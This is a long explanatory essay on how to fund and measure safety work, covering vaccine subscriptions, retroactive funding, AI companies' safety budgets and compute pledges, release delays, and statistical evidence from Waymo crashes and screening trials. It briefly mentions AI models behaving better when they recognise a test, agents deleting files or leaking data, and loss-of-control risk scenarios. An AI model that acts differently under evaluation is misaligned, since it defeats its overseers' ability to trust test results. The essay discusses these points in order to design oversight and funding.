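The government should pay no more than $72 million a year. The company needs $300 million to finish developing the vaccine and $10 million a year to keep fresh doses in stock. If it values future income as Vu and colleagues assumed, it needs about $50 million a year for 15 years. Any fee between $50 million and $72 million leaves both sides better off. If the government paid only for doses used, at $20 each for 10 million doses in an outbreak, the company could expect $4 million a year, which wouldn't cover storage.

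The deal depends heavily on the chance of an outbreak. If it is 1 percent a year, the government should pay at most $36 million, and the company will refuse. The two sides can agree only if the chance is at least about 1.4 percent. A second vaccine for the same disease that is equally reliable but fails for unrelated reasons would be worth only $7.2 million a year, because it helps only when the first one fails.

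At $60 million a year, the country would pay $900 million over 15 years, with a 74 percent chance of no outbreak in that time. If none happened, opponents would call the money wasted. The contract can include surprise drills, which would give the government visible results and a better reason to pay. Officials could order the company to deliver 10,000 doses to a randomly chosen hospital within 48 hours, and withhold part of the fee if it fails. The drills would also show whether the 90 percent figure was too optimistic.

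A funder could pay an AI safety team in the same way, for example to stay ready to investigate accidents involving AI agents. The fee would cover staff, computing power and agreed access to companies' records, and the team would earn it by handling staged incidents. Its size would be much harder to justify than for the vaccine, because nobody has good figures on how often such accidents will happen or how much a fast investigation would help.

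### Paying after the work has proved useful

Retroactive funding pays people for work that has already turned out well. Judges don't have to predict which projects will succeed, and developers who expect a reward can raise money to get started. One supporter is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for building technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these technologies need better ways of funding public goods because often no company controls them, so none can easily charge for them.

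Buterin acknowledges problems with existing methods. Quadratic funding tops up small donations based more on the number of donors than on the size of their gifts. Projects therefore have to campaign for votes, which favors visible applications and leaves little for the obscure software they depend on. A retroactive fund run by Optimism, an Ethereum project, lets a small group of expert judges decide. This makes popularity matter less but gives an advantage to people who know the judges.

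Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, tries to fix this by asking easier questions. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, so he doesn't trust anyone to put a value on a whole project. Instead, each juror answers a small random sample of questions that compare two projects, such as which of two pieces of code contributed more to a secure messaging app, and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all the questions, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers sets the final shares. This is a reasonable way to divide a reward among contributors, but it doesn't determine how large the reward should be, which is the harder question when the harm never happened.

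Buterin's own essay illustrates the difficulty with an imagined pandemic in 2042, which disappears after two months because of air filters, pocket devices that detect the virus, masks and people staying at home when they test positive. In his scenario, simulations show that it might have been five times worse than Covid-19. A retroactive fund would have to pay for the difference between a simulated disaster and a minor outbreak, then divide the credit among the filters, the detectors and the public. The filter makers would have a strong incentive to favour the most frightening simulation. Defences that work earlier leave less evidence, so if the filters had worked so well that nobody noticed the virus, there would be no pandemic to simulate and probably no reward.

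The method works much better for harms that happen often, or that affect some places and not others. If attackers exploit a software flaw in hospitals that haven't installed a fix, comparing them with hospitals that have installed it gives a fair picture of what the fix was worth. A fund could also reward things it can count without waiting for an attack, such as how many utilities still use a free security tool after three years. Judges should check whether the users depend on the tool, because paying for installations encourages people to install it even where it's of little use.

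Retroactive funding also requires teams to trust that the funder will pay. A team with a 10 percent chance of success needs a reward of at least ten times its costs to break even on average. But a funder that sees no disaster may be tempted to decide that the danger was never serious and refuse to pay. The promise is more believable if the funder puts the money in an independent account at the start, with written rules for judging.

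### Customers and investors

Private investors fund defensive work when customers will buy the result, as banks buy security software. Payment comes from sales, and buyers have their own reasons to check that the product works. A grant for such work mostly replaces money that someone else would have spent.

Private companies can pay large sums for a drug that has customers. In December 2026 F2G (2026), a British company developing a drug for rare and deadly fungal infections, announced that Shionogi would buy it for $800 million. Shionogi will pay another $150 million if American regulators approve the drug and up to $600 million if yearly American sales pass certain levels. Doctors will want to use this drug as soon as they can. An antibiotic that they keep in reserve would earn its developer little or nothing from sales payments like these, even if it might one day save many lives.

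Governments sometimes use both kinds of payment for one product. In the United States, BARDA has ordered $36.9 million of cefiderocol, the Shionogi drug that England pays for by subscription, as a defence against biological threats. According to Shionogi, the contract could be worth up to $482 million and also pays for an American factory and research into new uses. The order is a purchase, and the factory money is push funding.

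A few AI safety products may attract investors too. The Alignment Project offers start-ups money from private venture funds, and its 2025 call was open to companies seeking $100,000 to about $2 million. Monitoring software for AI agents is a likely example, because companies that use agents want to stop them deleting files or leaking data. But customers choose products that protect their own interests, so an AI developer may prefer a monitor that rarely delays a release, even if a stricter one would be safer for the public. Customers may also find it hard to tell a good monitor from a bad one, since both will usually report that nothing is wrong. A philanthropist can help more by paying an independent laboratory to test competing products and publish the results than by investing in one of them.

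### Discounted tools and computing power

Companies can also give their products instead of money. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its AI cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The offer is open first to American organisations such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries.

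The offer could do a lot of good, but it isn't the same as a $1 billion grant. A company's list price is not its cost. Suppose a utility receives access with a list price of $1 million, and the computing power costs the company $300,000. The company has given up $300,000, plus anything the utility would otherwise have paid. If the utility would have bought $200,000 of access anyway, the offer added only $800,000 of access at list price. None of these figures measures how much safer the utility is. To judge that, a funder needs to know how many serious flaws the tools found and how many the utility fixed.

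Fixing flaws may be the bottleneck. If a tool finds 400 flaws and the utility's only engineer can fix five a week, the work will take 80 weeks, and more access to the tool won't speed it up. OpenAI's training and support should help, but paying for a second engineer might help more. Another funder could pay for the engineer while OpenAI provides the tools. Recipients should also ask what the tools will cost when the subsidy ends, because a utility that has built its security around one supplier will find it hard to switch.

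A gift of computing power is close to cash for researchers who would have bought it anyway. When the Alignment Project opened, the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits for its researchers, on top of the grants. Credits are worth less to a team in economics or theory that mostly needs to pay staff, so they should supplement a grant, not replace it.

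### Matching the method to the work

| Method | What releases the money | Work it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Agreement to do the work | Early research in which a negative result is useful | The work continues without achieving much |
| Staged grant or contract | A milestone, such as hiring a team or finishing a trial | Large projects with steps that an outsider can check | The team aims for the milestone and neglects quality |
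| Prize | Passing a test set in advance | A clear technical problem that many teams could solve | The test doesn't resemble the real danger |
| Purchase commitment | Delivery of a finished product | Vaccines and equipment close to completion | Payment waits for an outbreak, or the product expires |
| Subscription | Proof each year that the product or team is ready | Defences that people rarely use but need quickly | The supplier fails on the day |
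| Retroactive payment | Judges' decision that finished work was useful | Free tools with many users, and defences against frequent attacks | Early prevention leaves no evidence |
| Private investment | Expected sales to customers | Products that mainly protect the buyer | The public's safety comes second |
| Discounted tools | Use of the tool | Organisations with staff who can act on the results | The headline value exceeds the benefit |

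Most projects need more than one kind of funding, because the work changes as it succeeds. A team with an idea for detecting deception in AI models should start with a grant, since nobody will lend against an idea that will probably fail. If several teams produce working tests, a competition on models that none of them has seen can find the best one. Keeping the winning test up to date as models change is routine work that can go on for years, and a subscription shared by AI companies and governments would suit it. The first funder should ask early who would pay for this upkeep, because otherwise a successful test may go out of date when the grant ends.

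## Setting the safety budget inside an AI company

An outside funder can pay for a test that detects deception in AI models, but only the company that trains a model can run the test before release and hold back a model that fails. The company also decides how much money, staff and computing power its safety researchers get. A company that cared only about profit would still spend something on safety, because accidents drive away customers and lead to fines and lawsuits. The amount would depend mainly on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

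### What a profit-seeking company would spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied the same problem for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Under their assumptions, a company should never spend more on preventing break-ins than about 37 percent (1/*e*) of the loss it would otherwise expect from them. A company that expects to lose $10 million a year should spend at most about $3.7 million.

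The limit is well below $10 million because the first dollars buy the most protection. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two formulas, each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, and the company should stop spending when the next dollar would save less than a dollar. The best budget then depends on how much it costs to halve the risk. The table shows the best budget for a total expected loss of $10 million, first when the company bears all of it and then when it bears $2 million and outsiders bear the rest.

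| Cost of halving the risk | Best budget if the company bears everything | Total loss that remains | Best budget if it bears $2 million | Total loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.6 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |
| $1 million | $2.8 million | $1.4 million | $0.5 million | $7.2 million |
| $2.5 million | $3.7 million | $3.6 million | nothing | $10 million |
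| $5 million | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | nothing | $10 million |

The company spends most when protection is moderately expensive, because cheap protection takes little money and very expensive protection isn't worth buying. When outsiders bear most of the loss, the most the company will spend falls to 37 percent of its own $2 million share, or about $740,000, and in half of these cases it spends nothing. If halving the risk costs $1 million, another $2.3 million of spending would prevent $5.8 million of losses, but the company won't spend it because most of the savings go to outsiders.

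The 37 percent limit doesn't apply in every case. If the only protection available were complete and cost $8 million, a company should pay that to avoid a $10 million loss. The model also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, which makes it a poor guide to accidents that could bankrupt it. Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to everyone is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is $500 million. The formula would limit its safety spending to about $184 million a year, compared with $3.7 billion if it counted the whole loss.

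Real companies may spend more than this. Their founders and staff may care about harm to the public, and an accident could bring regulation that costs far more than the lawsuits. But neither reason would make a company spend close to what society could justify when everyone's losses are counted.

### When the developer sells to other businesses

AI developers often sell access to their models to other businesses, which then deal with the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, travel agencies use the model in chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers, not the provider. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes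 fewer accidents.

An AI provider may invest too little in safety because it has to bargain with customers over how much they pay for it. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each, or $10 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would receive $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying more as a group, but each one negotiates separately.

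A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so competing agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also lowers the profits that pay for safety, so more competition can reduce the total amount of safety work.

Tsoy then adds a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. If the rule covers the firms' finished products and is stricter than what they already do, the firms invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the rule covers the provider's model, the firms may cut back their own work, but total safety investment doesn't fall. A very strict rule can reduce profits so much that firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. These results are more encouraging than the earlier finding that weak standards for specialists can backfire, which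 Tsoy attributes to a simpler treatment of costs that leaves out bargaining and competition between firms. The two economic models give different results because their assumptions differ, and neither comes with data that would show which is right.

In Tsoy's model, subsidising a provider's safety training raises the total amount of safety training only once the firms have stopped adding their own. Until then, the firms fully offset the provider's extra training by doing less themselves. Subsidising the firms instead would raise the total.

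Tsoy's model covers frequent, relatively small failures, such as toxic answers and bad advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as companies collect more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators can enforce the rules perfectly. It is not a reason to expect that customers would pay a developer to prevent a disaster that mostly harms people who never bought the product.

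### Dividing computing power

Safety researchers compete for computer chips as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a company that at first gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research (making models stronger), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI along the way. Gan takes this risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

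A regulator in the model wants more safety research but limits how much customers lose. If the limit is 11.5 percent of the value customers get from the service over the 18 months, the company can take enough computing power from them to raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early research protects against all later danger, and customers lose less at that stage because the company has fewer chips and weaker AI models to offer them. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, early safety work reduces it to 14 percent.

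The company could take the computing power from capability research instead. This gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when the 18 months are over. Halving the share for capability research adds only about four months to the wait, because the company's computing power keeps growing.

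Gan compares how much risk each source removes for the same loss to customers. The comparison depends mainly on how much computing power customers could use once capability research ends. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the results are for a loss to customers of at most 11.5 percent.

| Situation | Cheaper source of extra safety computing |
|---|---|
| Customers could use all the computing power that capability research releases | Customers |
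| Customers could use none of it | Capability research |
| Capability research takes more than 64 percent of computing power at the start | Capability research, whatever customers could use |
| Capability research takes less than 42 percent at the start | Customers, even if they could use none of what it releases |
| Customers can lose more than about 30 percent of the value of the service | Capability research |
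| Safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes | Customers |

The third row may describe Anthropic. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of the year. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety computing by slowing capability research. But the remaining 73 percent or more also covers free users and internal work, so capability research could account for less than 64 percent.

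These results come from an invented scenario, not from measurements of safety research, and the last row could easily apply. The model also has only one company, which obeys the regulator and has no rivals that react. The exact figures matter less for the advice to do safety work early than for the choice between the two sources, though that advice could fail if stronger models made safety research much more productive. A company that plans to reach 15 percent "eventually" should therefore explain why it is waiting.

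### A share of research spending

The simplest rule for a budget is a fixed share of research spending. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share is easy to understand and grows with the company, so safety researchers don't have to argue for more money each time the company expands.

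An auditor can check total research spending against the company's accounts, but companies have no standard way of separating safety from other research, so they can meet the target by relabelling. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, including $600 million on safety and $2.8 billion on training its models to follow instructions. The instruction training makes the models safer, but the company would do it anyway because customers want it. If the company counts both as safety research, the safety share rises from 6 to 34 percent with no new experiments. The company could also raise the share by paying a partner to do some of its capability research, which would shrink the total.

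An auditor can reduce the relabelling of other work as safety by asking which work the company would stop if the target disappeared. Even without relabelling, a one-third target can waste money if the company has to spend it before it has enough good researchers. A target that rises on set dates would give the company time to hire.

### A share of computing power

Computing power is in one way harder to misreport than money, because chips leave records of what they ran. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team doing this research, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar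 with the team's work, that the team never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

Outsiders couldn't easily have caught this sooner. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had or a schedule for handing over the promised share, and the four-year term let it put off most of the delivery. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 2.5 percent after three years. A better pledge would set a share of current computing power and require monthly reports on it.

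Anthropic has published a figure without making a pledge. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Aditya Soni. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classed as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally. But a company can choose a favorable week to measure, and the figure depends on how Anthropic labels its own work. The 6 percent also covers only research computing, while OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of all its computing power. Anthropic's share on that basis is probably about 4 percent or less.

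In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check such figures. A company would log every job its chips run, with the owner, the code, the data and the number of chip-hours. AI and human reviewers would classify each job, and the company would publish each category's share of chip-hours, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents for which executives can be held liable, such as financial reports.

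Dean and Larsen would count a job as capability research if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety work, but gives companies less credit for useful work that does both. They warn that a company could still misclassify jobs or run them on chips outside the log. They think basic auditing isn't reliable enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, an audit could confirm that capability research had fallen from 66 to 20 percent, as in one of their examples. It couldn't reliably tell a safety share of 4 percent from one of 8 percent, so auditing would work better for enforcing a limit on capability research than a minimum for safety.

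### Conditions on release

A company can also promise not to release a model until it meets certain safety conditions. This gives the rest of the company a reason to fund safety, though it doesn't set a budget directly. Suppose a new model will earn $100 million of profit a week, and the safeguards it needs will take ten weeks. If more staff and chips could cut that to six weeks, the company should be willing to pay up to $400 million for them.

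Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it, according to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic later promised more generally not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar policies. The 2022 delay shows that a company will sometimes give up a lot of money for caution, but it did not prevent a race.

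Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these promises as often vague and short on justification, but defends this as a consequence of starting early. Mature safety standards could take decades to develop, so Karnofsky would rather see companies try something, notice its problems and improve it. In this view, critics should look at how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

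Whether a company's revisions strengthen or weaken its policy matters more than how many it makes. An outsider can compare the old and new versions and check whether the company relaxed a limit shortly before one of its models would have reached it. Other ways around a release condition are harder to see. A company can test a model half-heartedly and report that it found no dangerous abilities, or use the model internally for months without releasing it. Internal use matters a lot when the model helps build its successor, so the conditions should apply to it too. Independent testers need access to the model during internal use and the right to publish what they find.

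### Delays

A company can also give safety work more time by postponing capability work. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build it. He announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

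Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough. Anthropic's October share filing is the best outside evidence that the delay is real, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements to investors carry legal risk. An earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if its rivals did the same, so the new pledge is firmer in that respect.

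Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, which makes sense, but the company decides which projects qualify. A team training models to follow instructions more reliably could plausibly claim the exemption while making the next model more useful.

Delaying one training run may also change the overall pace very little, because smaller experiments can continue and their results can feed into the next model. The AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. A six-week delay may still be enough for a specific job, such as protecting a model from theft, but it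 is a poor substitute for a research budget when nobody knows how long the research will take.

Anthropic could make its next delay easier to check by giving outside evaluators the planned start date and the conditions for going ahead before it announces anything. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators could confirm that the chips reserved for the training run went to safety work rather than other capability experiments.

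### Estimates from outside

Without figures from the companies, outsiders have tried to estimate safety effort from published work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had fallen over time at Anthropic and seemed to be rising at OpenAI, contrary to the companies' reputations.

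The method counts publications, and companies publish a biased sample of their work. They keep secret most of their research on making their leading models stronger, which makes safety's share of their research look too high. The count also left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, because they appeared only on a separate website. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project. The results are a fair description of what the companies choose to publish, but they are weak evidence of how the companies divide their effort.

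Headcounts avoid the problem of secret research. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. This rough estimate depends on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer may spend a third of her time testing models for dangerous abilities without having "safety" in her job title, and someone with "safety" in their title may mostly work on keeping chatbots polite.

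Headcounts will also become a less useful measure of safety work as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, so one safety researcher with many agents could do more than a larger team without them. Measuring computing power instead can understate safety work, because some of it relies more on human expertise than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

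The measures can differ widely. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on computing for research and gives 6 percent of it to safety. It also has 3,000 researchers who cost $1 million each, and 15 percent of them work on safety. Safety then gets $300 million of computing and $450 million of staff time, about 9 percent of the $8 billion spent on both. A critic could accurately report 6 percent, and the company could accurately report 15. Companies should publish the staff and computing figures together, using the same definition of safety work for both.

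## Measuring results when nothing happens

An AI company can report how many people and chips it gives to safety, but a funder also wants to know whether the work made anyone safer. A funder can learn almost nothing about this by waiting to see whether a rare harm happens.

### What quiet years can prove

A decade without harm is weak evidence about whether a programme against a 2 percent yearly danger works, and it is weaker still for rarer harms. If a defence cuts the yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 90 percent to 95 percent. A funder who began 50 percent sure that the defence works should be only 51 percent sure after ten such years. An attack is more informative, because it is about twice as likely if the defence is useless. If at least one happened in the ten years, the funder should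 be only 34 percent sure, though the defence may have worked as promised and the attack may have been bad luck.

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out what a clean record rules out. If a harm doesn't happen in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for its probability is about 3/*n*. The shortcut comes from asking how likely the harm could be before a clean record became too surprising:

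chance of *n* clean trials = (1 − probability of harm)^*n*

Setting the chance of *n* quiet years to 5 percent and solving for the yearly risk gives about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent takes about 300 quiet years, and below 0.5 percent takes about 600. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation only for samples larger than 30. For ten quiet years the exact formula gives 26 percent, so a decade without an attack rules out only yearly risks higher than that.

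Medical researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size to tell harm from the drug apart from ordinary illness.

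The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. A trial of 300 patients can't put the upper limit below 1 percent for any side effect, even one the drug can't cause.

A funder can collect 300 years of data in one year by monitoring 300 similar utilities. This works only if the utilities' risks are independent. If they all run the same software, 300 incident-free records may provide little more evidence than one. The funder also needs similar utilities without the defence for comparison, because the average risk may have been low all along.

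A clean record means little if nobody looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a study's researchers searched for harm, how many people the study covered and for how long. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary when asked. This is much better evidence that burglary is rare if 99 percent of residents answered than if 10 percent did. Likewise, a company that reports no data leaks by its AI agents should report how many of their sessions it checked.

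### Harms that happen often enough to count

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can measure its safety directly because car crashes are common. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. In an analysis published that September, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82 percent fewer, or roughly 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

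Waymo could make this comparison because it had many crashes to count, knew how many miles its cars had driven and had a group to compare its cars with. The miles are the *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 89 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved Waymo cars and were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It found ten involving Zoox, a rival. But Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which company's cars crash more often per mile.

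Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers takes some care because driverless car companies have to report even minor crashes, while people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data don't include it.

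The Institute cleaned the federal crash reports itself and discarded about a quarter of them because they were duplicates or weren't real crashes on public roads. It found that, across 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which strongly supports Waymo's own figure.

The average human driver may be too easy a comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the average includes impaired drivers and that Waymo mostly uses slower streets. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic braking, which older cars lack. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles is partial evidence against this explanation. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all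 human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

Waymo says on its blog that at least 841 people avoided injuries. That estimate assumes that average drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles. But some passengers would have taken a train, and others a taxi whose driver may be better or worse than average. Waymo's lower crash rate is well established, but the number of people spared injury is much less certain.

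Waymo's figures also don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The US has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's mileage, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo instead counts crashes that cause death or serious injury. Its cars had about 3, and human drivers would have had 58.

A funder can estimate in advance how many harms it needs to count. With two groups of equal size, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5 percent significance level requires roughly this many harms in the group without the defence:

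harms needed = 7.84 × (2 − fall) ÷ fall²

| True fall in the harm | Harms needed in the comparison group |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 15 |
| 50 percent | 47 |
| 25 percent | 220 |
| 10 percent | 1,500 |

If 1 percent of utilities suffer a serious attack each year, observing 47 attacks would require watching about 4,700 unprotected utilities for a year, along with 4,700 protected ones for comparison. Some harms from AI are common enough to measure this way. A company that wants to know whether a monitor stops its AI agents from deleting files by mistake could switch the monitor on for a random half of tasks and compare the number of mistaken deletions per million tasks with and without it.

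### When an early sign improves first

For rarer harms, funders have to rely on a *leading measure*, something they can observe now, such as a test result or a near miss, and use as a sign of future harm. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much a leading measure can improve without a matching fall in harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, an AI system chose which X-rays needed two readers and helped radiologists spot cancers.

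In a trial of AI in cancer screening, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. The rate of false alarms was the same. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the screening has missed them, and which are closer to the harm that screening should prevent. These were 12 percent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

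The trial still met its goal. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would be acceptable if it didn't raise interval cancers by more than 20 percent, and the data narrowly rule out a larger increase. Detecting a true fall of 12 percent would take about 1,000 interval cancers in the comparison group. That group had about 93, so the trial would have needed more than a million women.

Based on the rates, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Participants were randomly assigned to groups of nearly equal size, so the groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for the length of the trial. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to hurt anyone. The AI group also had fewer large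 cancers appear between screenings, 38 compared with 48, which is encouraging but could be chance.

Earlier results showed 29 percent more cancers found and 44 percent less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The reduced workload is a benefit even if the cancer results never improve. A funder interested only in breast cancer deaths would need a much longer trial.

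### Simulated attacks

A funder can pay for people or an AI system to attack a copy of a network with and without the new defence. If the attackers get in 18 times out of 20 without it and 6 times out of 20 with it, the defence clearly helps. Even if it stopped all 20 attacks, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

Simulations measure how often attacks succeed but not how often they occur, so they supply only part of the baseline risk. They also go out of date as models improve. The technology site Techzine reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A defence that held against last year's models would need new tests, and a simulation that the best models can complete no longer shows which of them is the most dangerous.

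Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the company's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so the simulations include few of the situations where only software would make a mistake.

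Developers can also learn to pass the simulation. If a security company knows which ten attacks the testers will use, it can block only those ten. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Testers should therefore keep some attacks secret, change them between rounds and run some tests without warning.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an intrusion that staff notice before any data are taken. Near misses are more common than disasters, and they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides to fix how its cars handled construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal records contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Waymo's crash comparison couldn't have revealed the problem either, because it leaves out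 freeways.

The number of recorded near misses depends heavily on what people report. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless car companies log a crash whenever a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The government then raised the threshold, so someone comparing 2024 with 2026 could mistake the effect of the new rule for safer driving. If managers' bonuses depend on having few near misses, their staff will soon stop reporting them.

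A funder should expect near-miss reports to rise when a good programme begins. The funder can check the reporting by looking back at serious incidents. If eight of the last ten came without any earlier warning in the records, staff are missing most near misses or keeping quiet about them.

Small incidents may also have different causes from large ones. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, the crash changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, and halving the number of such bumps might not prevent any deaths. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues by contrast that overall totals can work as publicity that plays down odd cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Someone with no stake in the total should read the individual reports as well as count them.

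### Faults found and fixed

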